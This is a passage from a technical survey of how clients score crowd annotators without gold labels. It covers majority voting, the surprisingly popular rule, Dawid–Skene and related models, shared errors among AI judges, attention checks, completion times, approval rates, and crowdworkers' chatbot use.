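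Including a few items with known answers can also make the majority more likely to be right. In a photo-moderation example from Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases*, three workers each label 20 photos, of which five have known answers. If a worker gets fewer than four of the five right, the software ignores their labels when it calculates agreement on the other 15. The filter is crude, since by the binomial formula a worker who flipped a coin would pass 19 percent of the time and one with 90 percent accuracy would pass 92 percent of the time. It would not help with the coded comments unless some of the known answers involved the code.

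### Disagreement as redundant work

Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025), in *Minority Reports*, used agreement to decide which labels a client should pay for. They worked with Quality Match, an annotation company, on images from car cameras. In the larger of two datasets, 94 annotators answered six questions about 32,741 image segments, such as whether the object was a human being or was on a bicycle. Between five and twelve people answered each question about each segment, giving about 1.04 million responses. The second dataset had 18 annotators and 16,000 segments, with 11 responses for each segment.

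A "minority report" is a response that differs from the majority vote or is marked "can't solve". These made up about 4 percent of responses in the first dataset and 5 percent in the second. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict them from the image, the annotator and how long the annotator had been working. The odds of a minority report were up to 54 times higher for the worst annotators and about 20 times higher for the most ambiguous images. They were also higher at the start and end of a long stretch of work.

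They then simulated a system that cancels assignments likely to end in a minority report. It collects data on all the work for the first 36 hours and updates its predictions every hour after that. It cancels an assignment only if it already has data on the annotator and an answer to the same question.

| Rule in the simulation | Responses saved | Majority labels unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only near-certain minority reports | 22.4% | 99.1% |
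| Intermediate cut-off | 39.5% | 97.5% |
| Cancel even unlikely minority reports | 60.9% | 96.4% |
| Cancel every eligible repeat, with no prediction | 68.7% | 96.5% |

The third rule would have saved about 160 hours of labelling but changed roughly 7,000 of the 196,446 majority labels. The last rule, which ignores who the annotator is, saved even more and preserved the labels just as well. When a client can accept that many changed labels, most of the saving comes from asking fewer people, and predicting who will disagree adds nothing. Prediction is more useful for a client who wants to keep nearly all the labels. Without it, the best result that kept at least 99 percent of them saved only 11.7 percent of responses, about half as much as the first rule.

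All of these figures are based on defining the majority vote as the truth, which the researchers openly acknowledge. If most annotators mistake a mannequin for a pedestrian, the correct label counts as a minority report, and a system that cancels it and keeps an incorrect one is not charged with an error. For questions as simple as whether something is a human being, where agreement is around 96 percent, the majority is probably right nearly all the time.

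The assumption would do more harm with the comments. The model gives each annotator a single skill value, so Ben's correct labels on coded comments would count as evidence that he is generally unreliable. The system would then be more likely to cancel his later assignments, which would remove the labels that could have shown the majority was wrong. Counting "can't solve" as an error also counts against honest annotators, who should choose it when an image is unreadable.

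### The case for the majority

Even so, majority labels can be very accurate. If five annotators are each right 80 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 94 percent of the time. With 11 annotators, this rises to 99 percent. When the reference is that accurate, the slope in the match-rate formula is close to one, so agreement with the majority is almost as informative as a perfect gold test. The client also gets a majority label for every item without hiring an expert.

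More complicated methods often fail to improve on majority voting. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, compared it with statistical models that estimate each annotator's reliability and weight their labels accordingly. Across ten real datasets, majority voting was more accurate than most of the models, and only their own new model beat it by a statistically significant margin. Their explanation is that in ordinary crowdsourcing each item usually has five or more labels and most workers are good. The models are more useful when there are three or fewer labels per item or many unreliable workers.

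Selecting annotators by agreement can improve the combined labels too. When Kurvers and colleagues put people into groups of three, the groups whose members agreed more with each other made more accurate majority decisions.

A client can demand a clearer majority on difficult items. Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of δ-margin Majority Voting for Quality Assurance*, analyse a scheme that keeps collecting votes on an item until one label leads by a fixed margin δ. If each vote is right with probability p, the final label is correct with probability

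p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)

With p = 0.7 and a margin of three votes, this is 93 percent. The calculation requires that annotators vote independently, without seeing earlier votes, and that their average accuracy on the item stays the same while votes come in.

Extra votes help only if p, the chance that an annotator is right, is above one half. On the coded comments, each annotator is right only 20 percent of the time, and a label that wins by three votes is correct only 1.5 percent of the time. Hiring more people from the same crowd makes the wrong label look more certain and makes Ben's score worse.

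### Looking for surprisingly popular answers

Asking annotators how sure they are and trusting the confident ones may not help when the majority is wrong. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) paired people's answers after the fact and took the more confident person's answer. This worked when most people were right, but when most were wrong, it did worse than the better of the two people alone, because people were more confident in common answers, whether or not those answers were correct.

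Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask each person both to answer the question and to predict how other people will answer it. They then pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call the "surprisingly popular" answer.

The main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. People who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them, while those who say no usually know about Harrisburg and expect to be in the minority. Both groups therefore predict a high share of yes votes. The actual share is lower, so the method selects "no".

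The same could happen with a coded comment. In a constructed example, 30 percent of annotators know the code and mark the comment as harmful. The other 70 percent mark it as harmless and expect only 5 percent of people to call it harmful, while those who know the code expect 25 percent to. The average prediction is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 25, or 11 percent, but the actual share is 30 percent. "Harmful" is therefore the surprisingly popular label, even though most annotators didn't choose it.

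Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and artwork prices. The rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority voting. On the 290 questions where they also measured confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

The art questions show that a majority can do badly even when its members are experts. When a work was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the majority of the professionals did so only 10 percent of the time. They all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge repeatedly. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50 to about 25 percent.

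The benefit varied a lot between tasks. The rule cut errors by 48 percent for state capitals but by only 14 percent in the general knowledge study, the only one that used Mechanical Turk workers. On most of the general knowledge questions, people predicted a fairly even split, so the rule could rarely overturn the majority. A small trial could also easily miss the advantage. In simulations with 50 questions and 30 respondents each, the rule was significantly better than majority voting only 40 percent of the time.

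These experiments tested which answer to accept, but not whether matching the surprisingly popular answer is a good way to score annotators. Such a score would at least give Ben credit for the coded comments. The second question also takes annotators' time, so a client might ask it only for items where an expert minority seems likely.

The rule depends on the experts knowing they are a minority. In the constructed example, if the annotators who know the code assumed that everyone knew it and predicted that 95 percent would mark the comment as harmful, the average prediction would rise to 32 percent. The actual 30 percent would then be lower than predicted, and the rule would choose the same wrong label as the majority.

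## Estimating accuracy from labels alone

A majority vote counts every annotator equally, even when some are much more accurate than others. A client without gold labels can still estimate who is more accurate, because accurate annotators tend to agree with one another more than inaccurate ones do. Several statistical models use this pattern to estimate the true labels and each annotator's accuracy together. Most of these models assume conditional independence, meaning that for items with the same true label, annotators make errors independently of one another. If annotators share errors, the models can rank the best annotator last.

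### What matches reveal about accuracy

The simplest version comes from anthropology. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) wanted to find out what people in a community believe, such as which diseases they consider contagious, without knowing in advance the answers or who knew them best. Their method, cultural consensus theory, assumes that everyone shares one set of correct answers, that people's responses are independent of each other given those correct answers, and that the questions are equally hard.

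Person i knows a share D_i of the answers, called their competence, and guesses the rest at random, choosing each of the L options with equal probability. Their accuracy is therefore D_i + (1 − D_i) / L. With two labels, a competence of 0.8 gives an accuracy of 90 percent, and a competence of zero gives 50 percent.

Two people give the same answer if they both know it, or if at least one of them guesses and the answers happen to coincide. Adding up the cases gives

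match rate = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j) / L

and correcting for chance leaves only the product of their competences:

corrected match = (L × match rate − 1) / (L − 1) = D_i D_j

A single pair of annotators gives one equation with two unknowns, which has no unique solution. Three annotators form three pairs, which give just enough equations. In a hypothetical example, Gina, Hugo and Iris label the same comments as harmful or not harmful.

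| Pair | Match rate | Corrected match |
|---|---|---|
| Gina and Hugo | 70% | 0.40 |
| Gina and Iris | 66% | 0.32 |
| Hugo and Iris | 60% | 0.20 |

Multiplying Gina's corrected matches with Hugo and Iris, then dividing by the corrected match between Hugo and Iris, gives the square of Gina's competence, 0.40 × 0.32 / 0.20 = 0.64. Her competence is therefore 0.8, which makes Hugo's 0.40 / 0.8 = 0.5 and Iris's 0.32 / 0.8 = 0.4. Without using any gold labels, this shows that Gina is right 90 percent of the time, Hugo 75 percent and Iris 70 percent.

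However, competences of −0.8, −0.5 and −0.4 would produce exactly the same matches, and all three annotators would then be worse than chance. Cultural consensus theory rules this out by assuming that nobody has negative competence, which cannot be confirmed from the labels alone.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they estimated from matches correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the answer key. They then weighted the students' answers by estimated competence and recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. With only four students, two of them weak, they still recovered 37. In two university exams with multiple-choice questions, the correlations were 0.98 and 0.89.

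### The Dawid–Skene model

Competence is a single number, so it cannot show whether an annotator handles one label better than another. Eva, from the earlier gold-label example, recognises 60 percent of harmful comments and 98 percent of harmless ones, while Finn recognises 95 and 85 percent. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) introduced a model that can represent such differences. They developed it for patient records, where the true answer is often unavailable.

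In their model, every item has a hidden true label, and every annotator has an error table. Each row of the table stands for one true label and gives the probability that the annotator will choose each of the possible labels. Eva's row for harmful comments, for instance, reads 60 percent "harmful" and 40 percent "not harmful". The estimation goes round in a loop:

1. Start with provisional true labels, usually the majority labels.
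2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional ones to estimate their error table, and count how common each true label is.
3. Use the tables to recalculate the probability of each true label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

For step 3, the probability that an item's true label is k is proportional to

π_k × (the probability, for each annotator, of choosing the label they did if k is true, all multiplied together)

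where π_k is the share of items whose true label is k. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities is valid only under conditional independence.

Suppose that 5 percent of comments are harmful and that Eva's and Finn's tables are already known. If both mark a comment as harmful, the calculation for "harmful" is 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.0285, and for "not harmful" it is 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.00285. The comment therefore has a 91 percent probability of being harmful. The probability is 12 percent if only Finn marks it and 8 percent if only Eva does. When the loop returns to step 2, a comment that both marked counts as 0.91 of a harmful comment and 0.09 of a harmless one.

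Labels from only two annotators don't provide enough information to estimate each annotator's table. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model to combine labels from two AI classifiers, so the researchers took starting values from 400 gold labels made by people and built in the assumption that each classifier was right more often than wrong.

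As with negative competences, the loop can settle on a solution with the labels swapped, so that "harmful" means "harmless" and every table is reversed. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, used a few gold items for each label to correct the swap. Starting from the majority labels usually prevents it, but this relies on the majority being right more often than not.

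### Difficult items, spammers and unclear labels

The Dawid–Skene model treats all items with the same true label as equally hard. GLAD, a model from 2009, adds a difficulty for each item. In the form that *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives, the probability that annotator m labels item i correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−α_m β_i))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is higher for easier items. An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 88 percent of the time when β is 2 and 62 percent when β is 0.5. As β approaches zero, everyone approaches 50 percent. This suits blurry photographs, but it doesn't suit coded comments that 80 percent of annotators get wrong. Strong agreement on "not harmful" looks the same to the model as an easy comment that really is harmless.

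An error table also makes it possible to tell a poor annotator from one whose labels contain no information. Raykar and Yu (2011), in *Ranking annotators for crowdsourced labeling tasks*, define a spammer as someone whose labels don't depend on the true label. For two labels, their score is

(sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

where sensitivity is the share of harmful comments the annotator recognises and specificity is the share of harmless ones. A perfect annotator scores 1 and a spammer scores 0. Someone who marks every comment as harmless would be right 95 percent of the time if 5 percent were harmful, but their score is (0 + 1 − 1)², or zero.

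Finn scores 0.64 and Eva 0.34, although Eva makes fewer errors on ordinary comments. This is because the score gives both labels equal weight, however rare one is. Because of the square, an annotator who gets 90 percent of each kind of comment wrong also scores 0.64, the same as one who gets 90 percent right. Raykar and Yu intended this, since a client can flip the labels of someone who is reliably wrong. A manager deciding whom to retrain would still want to distinguish between the two.

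Many crowdworkers label only a few items, so the estimates in their tables are uncertain. To allow for this, Raykar and Yu recalculated the scores on 100 random resamples of the data and ranked annotators by the lower end of the 95 percent interval. This protects a client from trusting a lucky newcomer, but it also ranks good newcomers lower than they deserve.

CrowdTruth deals with unclear items and labels without estimating a true label at all. Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, calculate three qualities that depend on one another:

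- An annotator's quality is their agreement with other individual annotators multiplied by their agreement with the rest of the group combined. Clear items and good colleagues count for more.
- An item's quality is the average agreement between the people who labelled it, with more weight on good annotators.
- A label's quality is how likely one annotator is to choose it on an item where another has chosen it, again with more weight on good annotators and clear items.

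All the qualities start at 1, and the calculation repeats until they settle. This is meant to keep ambiguous items from lowering annotators' quality scores, and careless annotators from lowering items' scores. For example, if ten people label a comment and split five to five, 20 of the 45 pairs agree, so the comment's quality in the first round is 0.44. If they split nine to one, 36 pairs agree and its quality is 0.80.

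An annotator therefore loses less for disagreeing with colleagues on the evenly split comment, which is reasonable. But if Ben is the only one of the ten who recognises a coded insult, the nine-to-one split makes the comment look clear, and his correct label counts against him almost twice as heavily as a disagreement on the evenly split comment would. CrowdTruth's annotator score is a refined measure of agreement, so it can't distinguish an expert who correctly disagrees with the majority from an annotator whose judgements are merely eccentric.

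### Comparisons with majority voting

Paun and colleagues compared majority voting with six statistical models on four sets of human labels. They checked each method's combined labels against gold labels. To test how well each method scored the annotators, they correlated its estimates of annotator accuracy with the annotators' accuracy on the gold labels. Phrase Detectives, the largest dataset, comes from an online game in which players mark what phrases in a text refer to.

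| Task | Correct labels: majority | Correct labels: Dawid–Skene | Annotator correlation: majority | Annotator correlation: Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a word | 99% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Order of two events | 94% | 94% | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Whether one text implies another | 90% | 92% | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Phrase Detectives | 88% | 94% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The model made no real difference on the first two tasks, where majority labels were already very good. On the other two, it scored annotators clearly better. The advantage was largest for 19 established, good players of Phrase Detectives, for whom the correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.99. In that game, a few skilled players had done most of the labelling alongside many weaker ones, and a majority vote gave every player the same weight.

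Seven other players had admitted to spamming. Their median accuracy was 55 percent, but the best of them reached about 74 percent, higher than the weakest of the good players. The spammer whose table the researchers examined chose "new to the text", the most common label, at least 92 percent of the time whatever the true label was. The Dawid–Skene model gives almost no weight to such a player's answers, because they are about equally likely for every true label.

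These results are more favourable to the models than those of Li and colleagues. Across their 19 datasets, Dawid–Skene averaged 83.1 percent correct labels and majority voting 82.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. GLAD had almost the same average as Dawid–Skene, but its gains were more consistent and were significant at the 5 percent level, though not at 2.5 percent. GLAD also took more than three hours on a dataset that majority voting finished in 3.5 seconds.

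Error tables helped most when workers treated the possible labels very differently, as in a task about recognising emotions in faces. The tables did worse when there were too few labels to fill one in for each worker, or when one true label was rare. With ten possible labels, each table has 90 independent entries, and 67 labelled items from a worker are too few to estimate them all well.

Simulations can show much larger gains. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), Dawid–Skene recovered six to seven percentage points more true labels than majority voting, and about three points more when none of the simulated annotators was adversarial. The simulated annotators voted independently, which is the model's main assumption. Real annotators may not, which may be part of the reason gains on real data are smaller. Dawid–Skene and GLAD nevertheless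 remain standard baselines, for example in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) and *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026).

### When annotators share errors

Now suppose Hugo and Iris trained together and picked up the same misconceptions. Hugo is still 75 percent accurate and Iris 70 percent, but they are both wrong on 15 percent of comments instead of 7.5 percent. Their match rate rises from 60 to 75 percent, and their corrected match from 0.20 to 0.50. Gina's match rates with them stay the same.

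| Annotator | True competence | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gina | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Hugo | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Iris | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Gina falls from first to last even though her labels are unchanged. The high match between Hugo and Iris counts as evidence in the calculation that both are competent, so Gina's lower matches with them are attributed to her errors.

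The three matches don't reveal the problem. The method has three equations and three unknowns, so the wrong competences reproduce the matches exactly. The Dawid–Skene model has the same limitation with three annotators and two labels. The labels provide seven independent frequencies, and the model has seven quantities to estimate (one for how common harmful comments are and two for each annotator), so no data is left to check the model against.

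Adding a fourth annotator, Jon, gives six pairs but only four competences. If the annotators' errors are independent, the product of the two pairs' corrected matches is the same however the four are split into pairs, because it equals the product of all four competences. If Jon's competence is 0.6, his corrected matches are 0.48 with Gina, 0.30 with Hugo and 0.24 with Iris.

| Split into pairs | Product with independent errors | Product when Hugo and Iris share errors |
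|---|---|---|
| Gina–Hugo and Iris–Jon | 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096 | 0.40 × 0.24 = 0.096 |
| Gina–Iris and Hugo–Jon | 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096 | 0.32 × 0.30 = 0.096 |
| Gina–Jon and Hugo–Iris | 0.48 × 0.20 = 0.096 | 0.48 × 0.50 = 0.240 |

The odd product shows that some annotators share errors, but not which ones. The same six matches could arise if Hugo and Iris were independent and highly competent, and Gina and Jon shared errors. If only one pair shares errors, the client can identify it by adding a fifth annotator, leaving Jon out and repeating the check with the other four. If the check still fails, Hugo and Iris are the pair sharing errors.

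The products can also differ by chance. For the four students whom Romney and colleagues analysed in detail, the three products were about 0.05, 0.01 and 0.07. With only 40 questions, each corrected match has a standard error of up to 0.16, so these differences are very weak evidence about shared errors. A useful check needs many more items or many more annotators.

### What the one-factor test misses

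For larger groups, cultural consensus theory uses factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain a table of correlations or matches. If people agree only because of their competence, one factor should explain nearly all of the pattern. Romney and colleagues require the first factor to be positive for everyone and several times as large as the second. In the general knowledge test, it was about five times as large.

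The test can detect when a group has no common set of answers. When 24 people in Guatemala classified 27 diseases as contagious or not, the first factor explained 69 percent of the variation and the second 8 percent. When 23 people said which diseases needed hot or cold remedies, the figures were 23 and 20 percent, and 11 people had negative values on the first factor. The researchers concluded that these people had no shared beliefs about hot and cold remedies.

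Passing the one-factor test shows that people share an answer key, but the key may be wrong. The method got only one general knowledge question wrong, which asked whether the star of the film *Spartacus* was called Burton. Most students said yes, although the star was Kirk Douglas. Their answers had passed the test easily, and the method gave the wrong answer with near certainty.

The same thing happens with the coded comments. In the crowd constructed earlier, 20 percent of comments use a code, and typical annotators mislabel 80 percent of those and 10 percent of the plain ones. Two typical annotators match on 79 percent of all comments, while a perfect annotator matches each of them on 76 percent. A single factor fits these match rates exactly, but it puts the typical annotators' accuracy at 88 percent, when it is actually 76, and the perfect annotator's at 84 percent instead of 100.

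This is the right result for an anthropologist studying beliefs, who wants to measure the shared belief, but it gives the client a "competence" score that measures only how much an annotator agrees with the others.

If a second annotator were also perfect, the two would match on every comment, whereas a single factor predicts a match rate of only 73 percent. In a crowd of 40, one unusual pair would hardly change the overall test, so the client would have to check individual pairs to notice. Even then, the pair would look just like two annotators who copy from each other.

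### Models that allow shared errors

Recent work on this problem mostly concerns AI models that act as judges, because they often share training data and therefore mistakes. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for every pair of judges. If J_j is 1 when judge j votes "harmful" and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes, given the true label, is proportional to

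exp(Σ_j h_j J_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk J_j J_k)

Here h_j describes how readily judge j votes "harmful", and W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "harmful" together. When every W_jk is zero, the judges are independent. In the most flexible version, the W_jk terms also depend on the true label, so how much the judges agree can be evidence about that label.

With certain kinds of shared errors, a method that assumes judges err independently will provably keep making mistakes, even with an unlimited number of judges. In a constructed example, 70 percent of judges vote "not harmful" on every harmless comment. On three quarters of harmful comments, 90 percent vote "harmful", but on the other quarter, 90 percent fall for the same trick and vote "not harmful". Each judge is right 70 percent of the time on both harmless and harmful comments. A method that assumes independence will get all the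 trick comments wrong. A model that accounts for this pattern can get them right, because a 90 percent vote for "not harmful" never occurs on a harmless comment.

That pattern is unusually convenient. Large majorities choose "not harmful" for both the coded comments and plain harmless ones, so the size of the majority is a much weaker clue there.

Balasubramanian and colleagues tried their models on real data with six AI judges. The table shows the share of correct labels on three tasks.

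| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Most flexible model with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a passage to a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Toxicity of a comment | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Accuracy of a news summary | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains are large, and the models learned from the judges' votes without true labels. But in the toxicity test, a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its human annotators had marked it toxic. The result therefore shows that the model is better at predicting the majority's label, and an error shared by most annotators would count as correct.

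*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates judges' scores into one factor for true quality and others for shared influences, such as a preference for long answers. On 12 benchmarks, this reduced errors by up to 26.8 percent compared with other ways of combining the scores. The mathematics can separate the factors, but identifying which one is quality requires an extra rule. By default, Zhao and colleagues choose the factor that explains most of what the judges have in common. In the crowd that doesn't know the code, that factor would be the ordinary, mistaken reading of the comments.

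Both studies measured how accurate the combined labels were, but neither tested whether the method ranks human annotators correctly. People would be harder to model this way. Six judges form only 15 pairs, and each judge can label every item, whereas a hundred annotators form 4,950 pairs, many of which may have few or no items in common. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest starting with a simple model and moving to a more complex one only if judges still agree more than the simple model predicts.

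Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of items rated by people to identify the quality factor, as an alternative to their default rule. The client's set would have to include coded comments labelled by someone who knows the code, because both readings give the same answer on plain comments.

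## Attention checks, speed and approval history

A client can also score annotators without checking any of their labels. Attention-check results, completion times and approval histories are easy to collect. Each is meant to indicate something that correlates with accuracy, but each can also be high or low for other reasons.

| Score | What the client records | What clients infer | Other reasons for a good score | Other reasons for a poor score |
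|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Share of obvious questions answered correctly | Care | The annotator has seen the check before | The check is ambiguous or the marking too strict |
| Completion time | Seconds per item or per job | Effort, if the time is long enough | The annotator took a break or got stuck | The annotator is experienced or knows the subject |
| Approval history | Share of past jobs that clients accepted | Past quality | Earlier clients rejected almost nothing | Earlier clients rejected correct labels |

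### Attention checks

The best evidence for attention checks comes from *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2022). In that study, 900 Mechanical Turk workers answered four checks, such as the statement "I work 28 hours in a typical workday". The number of checks a worker passed correlated at 0.69 with how many of three images they identified correctly, and at 0.67 with their score on six reading questions.

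These correlations are high partly because a third of the workers came from a block list kept by CloudResearch, a company that vets workers and employed several of the researchers. Mixing known bad workers with good ones makes any measure of care look more powerful. Workers on the company's approved list passed 3.87 of the four checks on average, so the checks could barely distinguish between them.

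Attention checks are especially good at detecting random answers. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016), workers judged whether descriptions matched images, and each job of 58 judgements included three obvious checks, such as "A very tall sailboat" next to a picture of a woman in a white dress. A worker's rating was the share of their last 30 checks they got right. Someone guessing at random would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching 80 percent. To be fair to workers with low ratings, the researchers also accepted any job with all three checks correct, which someone guessing would achieve one time in eight. They wrote 11,290 different checks so that workers couldn't memorise them. Many clients are less careful, and Hauser and colleagues note that workers learn to pass checks that researchers reuse.

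Removing everyone who fails attention checks may still leave poor data. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025), in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data*, gave questionnaires to 1,331 workers and asked each question twice in different words. They measured consistency as the correlation between a worker's two sets of answers. Nearly everyone could solve arithmetic problems such as 17 − 12, and removing those who couldn't made no difference. In the main experiment, also removing those who failed two common-sense checks raised average consistency only from 0.11 to 0.16 among workers recruited without any requirements.

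One reason may be that both common-sense checks required workers to agree, for instance that a runner is likely to be tired after a marathon in extreme heat, so someone who strongly agreed with everything would pass. A further check required workers to disagree that a person diagnosed with cancer is likely to feel glad. Fewer than 20 percent of workers passed all five checks, and even among those who did, average consistency was below 0.5. The marking was so strict that a careful worker who chose 2 instead of 1 on the seven-point scale would also have failed.

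Attention checks can also resemble the task itself. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators rated AI answers, some of which the researchers had altered to deserve low scores. The researchers removed annotators who repeatedly failed to give these answers low scores, and had others redo their work. On a random sample, the final ratings matched those of a more experienced team 91 percent of the time. The study had no comparison group without checks, so it is unclear how much the checks contributed to this agreement.

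### Completion time

Time can reflect effort. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), annotators who could earn extra money spent 27 percent longer on each image and were also more accurate. But an expert may need less time than a beginner, so a client who judges quality by time may prefer the less accurate annotator. In a hypothetical example, Ben recognises a coded insult in five seconds, while Ana puzzles over it for 20 seconds and gets it wrong.

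Minimum completion times can exclude capable people. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (2021) estimated how long participants would need to read a survey at 200 words a minute, and failed anyone who took less than 70 percent of that time. For a 1,000-word survey, the minimum is three and a half minutes, but a fast reader could finish sooner and understand everything.

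Studies comparing time on task with verified accuracy have found weak or inconsistent relationships. Porter, Verdery and Gaddis (2016), in *Enhancing Big Data in the Social Sciences with Crowdsourcing*, asked 40 workers to look up mental health information on college websites and compared their answers with those of trained coders. The correlation between time and accuracy was 0.34, but with so few workers the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.59. Excluding the slowest tenth raised the correlation to 0.48, perhaps because some of those workers had left their computers. Excluding the fastest tenth lowered it to 0.29, and Porter and colleagues noted that some fast workers "may simply be good at it".

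In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger experiment in which 2,784 annotators checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Total time had almost no correlation with accuracy, measured against expert gold labels (below 0.04), but a simple correlation can miss a relationship that isn't a straight line. When the researchers divided annotators into four groups by speed and adjusted for factors such as age and attitudes to AI, slower groups tended to be more accurate.

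The relationship between time and accuracy also depends on how accuracy is measured. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers answered questions about videos. The time they took had a correlation of 0.23 with recall (the share of things in the video that they found) but only 0.04 with precision (the share of their positive answers that were right). In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), workers matched names in text to the people or things they referred to. Slower workers were significantly more accurate on three of 13 tasks and significantly less accurate on two.

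Practice makes it harder to interpret changes in an annotator's speed over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators whose median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under nine. Their agreement was stable during the biggest increase in speed and dropped most sharply only after their speed had levelled off, so a client who treated faster work as a warning would have intervened too early.

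Completion time is most useful for catching impossibly fast work, such as a 300-word comment labeled in two seconds. Among plausible times, it is a weak predictor of who is accurate.

### Approval history

On Mechanical Turk, clients can restrict a job to workers with a minimum approval rate, often 95 percent. Shimoni and Axelrod found that almost a quarter of 110 psychology papers from 2024 that used the platform had a cut-off around this level. They cite a study more than a decade old in which such a cut-off was enough to get good data without attention checks.

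Screening workers by approval rate no longer seems to work. In experiments, workers with approval rates of at least 95 percent were not significantly more consistent than workers recruited without any requirement. Hauser and colleagues attribute this to how rarely researchers reject poor work. Researchers using CloudResearch had rejected only 0.5 percent of 40 million submissions, although studies most often put the share of poor responses at 8 to 12 percent. Researchers reject so little because some ethics boards forbid them to withhold payment, checking takes time, and they worry about rejecting honest work.

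Suppose 10 percent of submissions are poor, and clients reject 0.5 percent of all submissions, every one of them poor. A poor submission then has a 5 percent chance of rejection, so a worker who submits only poor work would have an approval rate of about 95 percent, which is the usual cut-off.

A higher cut-off might help. Mechanical Turk's "Master" workers, whom Amazon selects by its own criteria, had an average approval rate of 99.67 percent and a consistency of about 0.7 in Shimoni and Axelrod's main experiment. But a cut-off of 99.6 percent would exclude a worker with a single unfair rejection until they had completed 250 jobs.

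Approval rates also pass on the faults of the scores earlier clients used. In a hypothetical example, three of every ten comments are coded, and earlier clients approved only batches that matched the majority on at least 80 percent of comments. They would have approved all of Ana's batches and rejected all of Ben's. A later client with perfect gold labels might never learn how accurate Ben is, because his approval rate would keep him from taking the test.

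A better record of past work can still be useful. CloudResearch vets workers by combining researchers' private lists of people they don't want back with its own tests and technical checks. In the study by Hauser and colleagues, approved workers answered an average of 5.25 of the six reading questions correctly, compared with 4.61 for workers who met the usual approval-rate requirements and 3.57 for blocked workers. CloudResearch had vetted workers with similar questions, so this is better evidence that people who are careful in one survey tend to be careful in others than that the list identifies expert annotators.

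### When annotators consult AI models

An annotator who asks a chatbot for the answer may still do well on attention checks, speed and approval history. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33 to 46 percent of Mechanical Turk workers on a summarisation task had used a language model. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the figure at about 30 percent, also on a summarisation task. Asking workers not to use a language model and making it harder to use one, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half. But summaries by workers who were asked not to use one contained fewer of the essential keywords, so preventing use can also make the work worse.

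Chatbot use seems to be much lower across online research as a whole than in summarising tasks, which are easy to hand to a chatbot. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their Prolific records, covering 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to answers in only 1 percent of the submissions, with no detectable increase over time. Although 68 percent of the workers had used it at least once, 5 percent of them accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

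The true rate could be higher, because three quarters of these workers also used other AI services whose histories the researchers didn't have. It could also be lower among ordinary workers, since everyone in the sample used ChatGPT every week. The rate may also differ in commercial annotation, because most work on Prolific is for research.

Clients rarely caught or penalised AI use. They approved 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7 percent of the others. They also approved all 60 AI-assisted submissions that had a payment decision and were for tasks whose instructions explicitly banned AI.

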